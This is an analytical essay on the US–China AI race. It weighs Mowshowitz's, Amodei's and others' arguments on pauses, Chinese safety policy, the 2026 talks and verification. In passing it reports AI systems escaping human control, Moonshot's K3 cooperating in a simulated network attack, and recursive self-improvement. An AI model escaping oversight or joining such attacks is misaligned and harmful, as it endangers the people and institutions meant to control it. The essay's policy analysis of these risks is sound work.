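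Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that America cannot stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. Mowshowitz makes much the same criticism when he claims that the AIs would win a flat-out race. Amodei could answer that both dangers are real and that nobody can know which will come first. That would justify fearing a Chinese lead, but an American superintelligence could still escape human control.

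Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted Amodei's latest answer to the objection about China. He agreed with Amodei that America has other ways to restrain China, that it must weigh fear of China against the need for safety, and that its advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also supported the three bills that Amodei wants in the annual defence act, though he said he had not read them in full: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

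Mowshowitz does not accept Anthropic's reason for competing at the frontier. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's success also draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence, and that its best practices are still woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. They disagree most about what should happen if the lead runs out before anyone has solved alignment. Under Amodei's limit, America would then have to keep pace with China, whereas Mowshowitz thinks that whoever finishes first in those conditions loses.

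### Whether advice on winning feeds the race

Mowshowitz's opening demand in May 2025, that a government which puts winning first should at least try to win, drew its sharpest criticism from people who share his fears. Richard Ngo called the mistake "jumping down the slippery slope", meaning that someone sees a situation tending towards a bad outcome, becomes irritated with people who are not heading there efficiently, and corrects them. He compared this to lecturing a kind shopkeeper for charging less than the market price, and ended with a joke about an engineer on the scaffold who notices why the guillotine has jammed and tells the executioners. His examples also included Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and the tests of AI abilities that safety researchers build because the laboratories would build them anyway.

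The commenter orthonormal defended Mowshowitz as showing readers with a different goal what their own goal requires. That defence works for the chip rules, except that Mowshowitz himself says Western companies would buy the chips Nvidia could not sell to China. The controls would then slow China but give more compute to the companies at the frontier, which does not help someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence soon. Thane Ruthenis, a third commenter, mentioned a better reason for such a person to support the controls. If the West holds the chips, it can more easily enforce a ban on building superintelligence, or negotiate one with China.

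Ruthenis called this a solid argument but would still give it up in exchange for a few more years before human-level AI. He welcomed American mistakes that slow everyone, and also those that slow only America, such as failing to build power plants. He thought even policies that send chips and talent abroad might be good, because other countries would use them less well or for other purposes. He wrote that China in particular had neither the will nor the motive to race unless American companies provoked it. Another reader, sanxiyn, objected that DeepSeek's founder had set out to overcome this Chinese reluctance to innovate. Kimi K3 has since come within a few months of the best American models, which makes it riskier to count on Chinese companies wasting the chips.

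The defence fails for other parts of the post, where Mowshowitz does much more than show opponents what follows from their premises. He also asks for more power for data centres and for visas to bring the best researchers to American laboratories, and he says in his own voice that he strongly wants America to lead when superintelligence comes. Ngo's objection applies to these parts, because an official could follow that advice, ignore the warnings and reach superintelligence sooner.

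Mowshowitz can consistently want everyone to stop and also want a lead, if he thinks of the lead as insurance. If someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, he would rather it were a country with time to spare. A lead also gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have equally good models, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. In *AI #197*, after a week of alarm about advances in code-breaking, Mowshowitz wrote that some of AI's new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead.

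China, however, has no reason to see an American lead as insurance. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign any agreement that keeps it in second place for good. If Salib is right, America could hold the large lead Mowshowitz wants while waiting for an agreement, but it would have to offer to give up some of that lead to get one.

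## Whether China would cooperate, and the agreement he wants

Mowshowitz said in 2023 that China had no need to race and would gain if everyone stopped. This was a claim about China's interests, not a report of an offer from Beijing, and governments sometimes turn down deals that would benefit them. Evidence about what Chinese leaders fear can therefore support his claim without showing that they would sign an agreement.

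The claim matters most to people who share Mowshowitz's fear of superintelligence but still think America must keep developing AI. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes the argument he often hears from them. They say America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't. Thompson found that people who argue this often begin by admitting they aren't experts on China.

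The race argument is an argument against America pausing alone. If both countries stopped, the American lead would stay roughly where it was, and China could pull ahead only if it cheated. People often answer a proposal for both to stop as if America would stop alone. In September 2026, after Amodei had proposed a slowdown that included coordination with authoritarian governments where possible, Trump told reporters that those who wanted brakes wanted to "stop our progress". According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said America was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way.

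In *AI #173*, a June 2026 post, Mowshowitz quotes Scott Alexander as giving a 15% chance that talks on a mutual pause would succeed if America decided it wanted one now and approached China. Alexander gives about a 40% chance that the two countries will agree to a pause before the point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He counts only a well-designed pause that would satisfy both governments and most of the AI safety community, so his estimates depend on more than China's willingness. Mowshowitz wrote that with more time he could dispute or expand on Alexander's whole list of forecasts, but he did not give his own odds of a pause.

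A 15% chance is too low to rely on, but high enough to make asking reasonable. American companies could keep working while diplomats talked, so America would not necessarily lose its lead if the talks failed.

### What Chinese officials fear

In November 2026, a few days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned, much as Mowshowitz does, of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

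Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had described quite different fears in an essay two months earlier. He worried most that deepfakes and influence campaigns could damage social stability, and next that cyberattacks would make it easier to harvest personal data. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, points out that Chen did not mention human extinction. Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official writing, writes in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* that the ministry also warns of machine-written opinion so cheap and convincing that it could threaten the Party's hold on power. Cowhig adds that China still plans to advance on every front in AI.

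Chen's fears give the Party a reason to control AI, but little reason to negotiate with Washington about it. The Party can censor chatbots and punish the makers of deepfakes without American help. But regulating its own companies would not protect China from an escaped superintelligence that an American company had built. The *Qiushi* article therefore supports Mowshowitz's claim much better than Chen's essay does.

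Chinese state media have also given space to people who want to go slower. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the headline "Better slow than sorry". A *People's Daily* commentator asked him about superintelligence after an open letter called for a temporary ban on developing it. In April, Zeng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on existential risk. A widely reprinted Chinese commentary on the event stressed Sanders's idea of a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. That article also examined how more than 60 mainland media sources covered four Western essays. It found that the sources summarised the dangers credibly and with urgency, but often left out competition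 with America and the question of Party control.

Chinese readers can therefore find the case for a pause, which means the censors tolerate it. This is weaker evidence about the leadership's views. Its foreign ministry dismissed the American proposals for a slowdown in September as "fearmongering".

China's safety policy has moved further than that word suggests. In the same month, Beijing released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said no company, industry or country could handle AI safety alone. Thorbecke thinks these changes weaken the claim that America can't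 slow down because of China. She argues that a government so concerned with control has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked.

In *AI #196*, from late November, Mowshowitz noted that Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, expects China "to issue the smackdown on AI". If Wang is right, China would slow down without any agreement, and the race argument's premise that it never will would be false. But so far Beijing has mostly added rules while pressing companies to adopt AI widely.

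### Chinese companies and self-improving AI

Chinese developers used to publish very little about safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6% of them.

The largest Chinese AI companies have recently started to do more about safety. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of extreme risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot, whose K3 had cooperated in a simulated attack on a company network, reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of its latest model closed. A safety laboratory in Shanghai with ties to Fudan University also tested five leading open-weight models and found that the building blocks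 of a loss of control were already present and measurable.

None of these companies has promised to build less capable AI, and some are openly trying to automate their own research. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which helps build the next. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they would see self-improvement as a way to make good products faster, and would have less reason to fear it than Mowshowitz does.

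Jie Tang of Z.ai, who told Musk that China would match Claude Mythos within the year, has also said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation to keep the world safe. He is in much the same position as Amodei, who races while asking for a way to slow everyone down. Their willingness to race doesn't prove that either man would refuse an agreement.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that AI would probably match his own specialist programming within six months to a year. He felt he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race", because if he stopped working or sabotaged the training, other companies' models would end his career anyway. His reasoning about his own job follows the same steps as Thompson's argument. Liu also said that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most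 advanced AI, and that everyone should have cheap and open access to it.

Liu's post counts against Mowshowitz's view that China is a follower with no need to race. Even if the government is content to come second, its engineers may not be, and they now work only a few months behind the American frontier. But Liu presents racing as something he would rather not do, and an agreement that bound his competitors would remove his stated reason for racing.

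### The talks of 2026

Official US–China contact on AI safety had almost stopped before 2026. Late in Biden's term, the American government organised a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes the Trump administration as unenthusiastic about reviving the talks, and says the two governments mostly negotiated over chips while academics and companies kept in touch.

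In June 2026 the White House showed that it could stop an American model by using export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after Amazon had told officials of a way around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz considered the reason absurd, because the supposed loophole was asking the model to fix faulty code. In the same post, he cited a report that the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The administration had therefore halted the leading American model, with no matching step from China, while avoiding new restrictions on that model's Chinese rivals. He wrote that people who had believed its promise to beat China should be furious.

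Trump and Xi, who had met in May, met again in Washington in September. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that they agreed there to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to open a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called that month's session the first AI dialogue between the two countries, though their officials had held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024.

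An incident channel could matter a great deal if an AI system escaped and attacked computers in both countries, since each government might otherwise blame the other, but it would not prevent the escape. Neither government agreed to slow anything down, and Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi said that AI must stay under human control. Just after the summit, Trump ruled out cooperation on the technology itself, saying that a country in the lead does not open up to its rival.

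By November he had changed his tone. The day after meeting Xi at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that they wanted humans to stay involved in major military decisions. The one line on AI in China's official record calls for more communication and coordination, preventing security risks, and keeping AI always under human control. Thorbecke called Bessent's point the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation.

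Trump went from no brakes to joint guardrails in eight weeks, which is evidence against the idea that neither government would ever discuss limits. But neither he nor Xi has said what the guardrails are, and a company in either country could comply with everything published so far while training the most powerful model it can.

### What the two countries would have to agree

Mowshowitz's detailed requests in *AI #173* are for American companies, and the post contains no terms for a deal with China. He reviews Anthropic's proposed framework, which includes outside testing of advanced models and a government power to block dangerous ones. He supports both, but objects that the framework leaves out models that companies build and use internally, which he considers one of the main ways things will go wrong. He also objects that it offers nothing concrete on loss of control or on AI that automates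 research. At a minimum, he wants someone to look for these dangers and have a response ready. If nobody can think of a better response, he thinks it should be to stop.

An international agreement against the same danger would have to fill the same gaps. If it covered only models on sale, a company could secretly build a superintelligence without breaking any rule. It would also have to specify in advance which test results require both countries to stop, because neither would want to make that decision during a crisis.

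Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes a broadly similar pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). She accepts that restraint makes sense for a country only if it is confident enough that its rival is restrained too. To address the fear of cheating, she wants the pact designed so that it doesn't depend on trust.

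The agreement needs a way for each country to verify that the other is keeping its word. Chips are the obvious thing to check, since large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and look at what they are running. Checking chips would work less well against better training methods, which let a company get more from the same chips, or against distillation from a rival's model. Any inspection close enough to reveal a forbidden training run might also reveal trade secrets or military work.

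*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger of working with a rival depends on the area of research, and suggests that verification methods are one of the safer areas. The two governments could therefore work together on ways to check an agreement before deciding to sign one, and could still use that work later if negotiations failed. This fits Mowshowitz's complaint that Amodei's January essay did not propose building the means to slow down.

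Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, is not satisfied with general plans of this sort. When someone published a proposed implementation of an AI pause in June, he objected that it did not explain how to implement it. Mowshowitz relayed this serious criticism in a single line without answering it. Supporters of a pause have to say who decides when it ends. If it lasts until alignment is solved, the two governments need a test for that, and researchers have not agreed on one. Supporters also have to account for third countries, because a pause that covered only American and Chinese territory would give companies from both countries a reason to move their work elsewhere. Chinese laboratories have already trained on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

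### The suspicion of containment

Many people in China doubt that the Americans who propose a slowdown are sincere. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that, when talks were about to resume in September, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that America could use safety talks to contain China. Chinese state media called the American proposals a "Cold War playbook". Trump made the opposite accusation, calling efforts to restrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

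The Chinese suspicion has some basis. At the G7 summit in June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set the world's rules for AI. Amodei said it should arrange access to frontier models and chips in a way that excludes China, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask what the coalition would offer China. Mowshowitz agreed that America must coordinate with its allies on the risks and share the benefits with them. His main complaint was that Washington was treating those allies too badly for a coalition to form.

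Mowshowitz has himself explained why countries left outside would not wait quietly. In *AI #173* he considered a world in which only America, or only the major laboratories, had superintelligence. He expected the rest to face extreme pressure from those who had it, and to respond by racing in ways that made the situation "maximally dangerous", especially if America kept up its present hostility in place of its earlier, relative benevolence. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, went further and wrote that a country about to face a rival's superintelligence might consider preventive action, up to outright war. (MAIM stands for mutual assured AI malfunction, the idea that states would sabotage any rival project that threatened to dominate them.)

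This is a better argument for a deal than the danger of unaligned AI alone, because it should also persuade people who think alignment will be easy. An American official who fully trusts American engineers to align AI still has to worry about what China would do just before they succeed. But the argument also makes the strict chip controls Mowshowitz favors harder to combine with cooperation, because they are meant to keep China well behind, and by his own account a country that sees itself being left behind has a reason to race or to strike.

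Export controls and an agreement can be combined if the controls are part of the bargain. Thane Ruthenis's suggestion that whoever holds the chips can more easily negotiate or enforce a ban supports this idea, since a country that controls the supply can offer chips or withhold them. But America would have to be willing to relax the controls in return for verified limits. Mowshowitz supports the controls because they keep compute from China, which is a reason to maintain them with or without negotiations.

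Salib, who doubts that China would agree to give up its chance of coming first, proposes a similar exchange. He argues that America must be prepared to threaten to hold China back (throttling) to get a mutual deal on the pace of AI development (pacing). The threat would give Beijing a reason to negotiate even if it doubts that superintelligence is dangerous. But many Chinese officials would see it as the containment they have been warning about, so the threat couldn't do much good unless the offer of a mutual deal was already credible.
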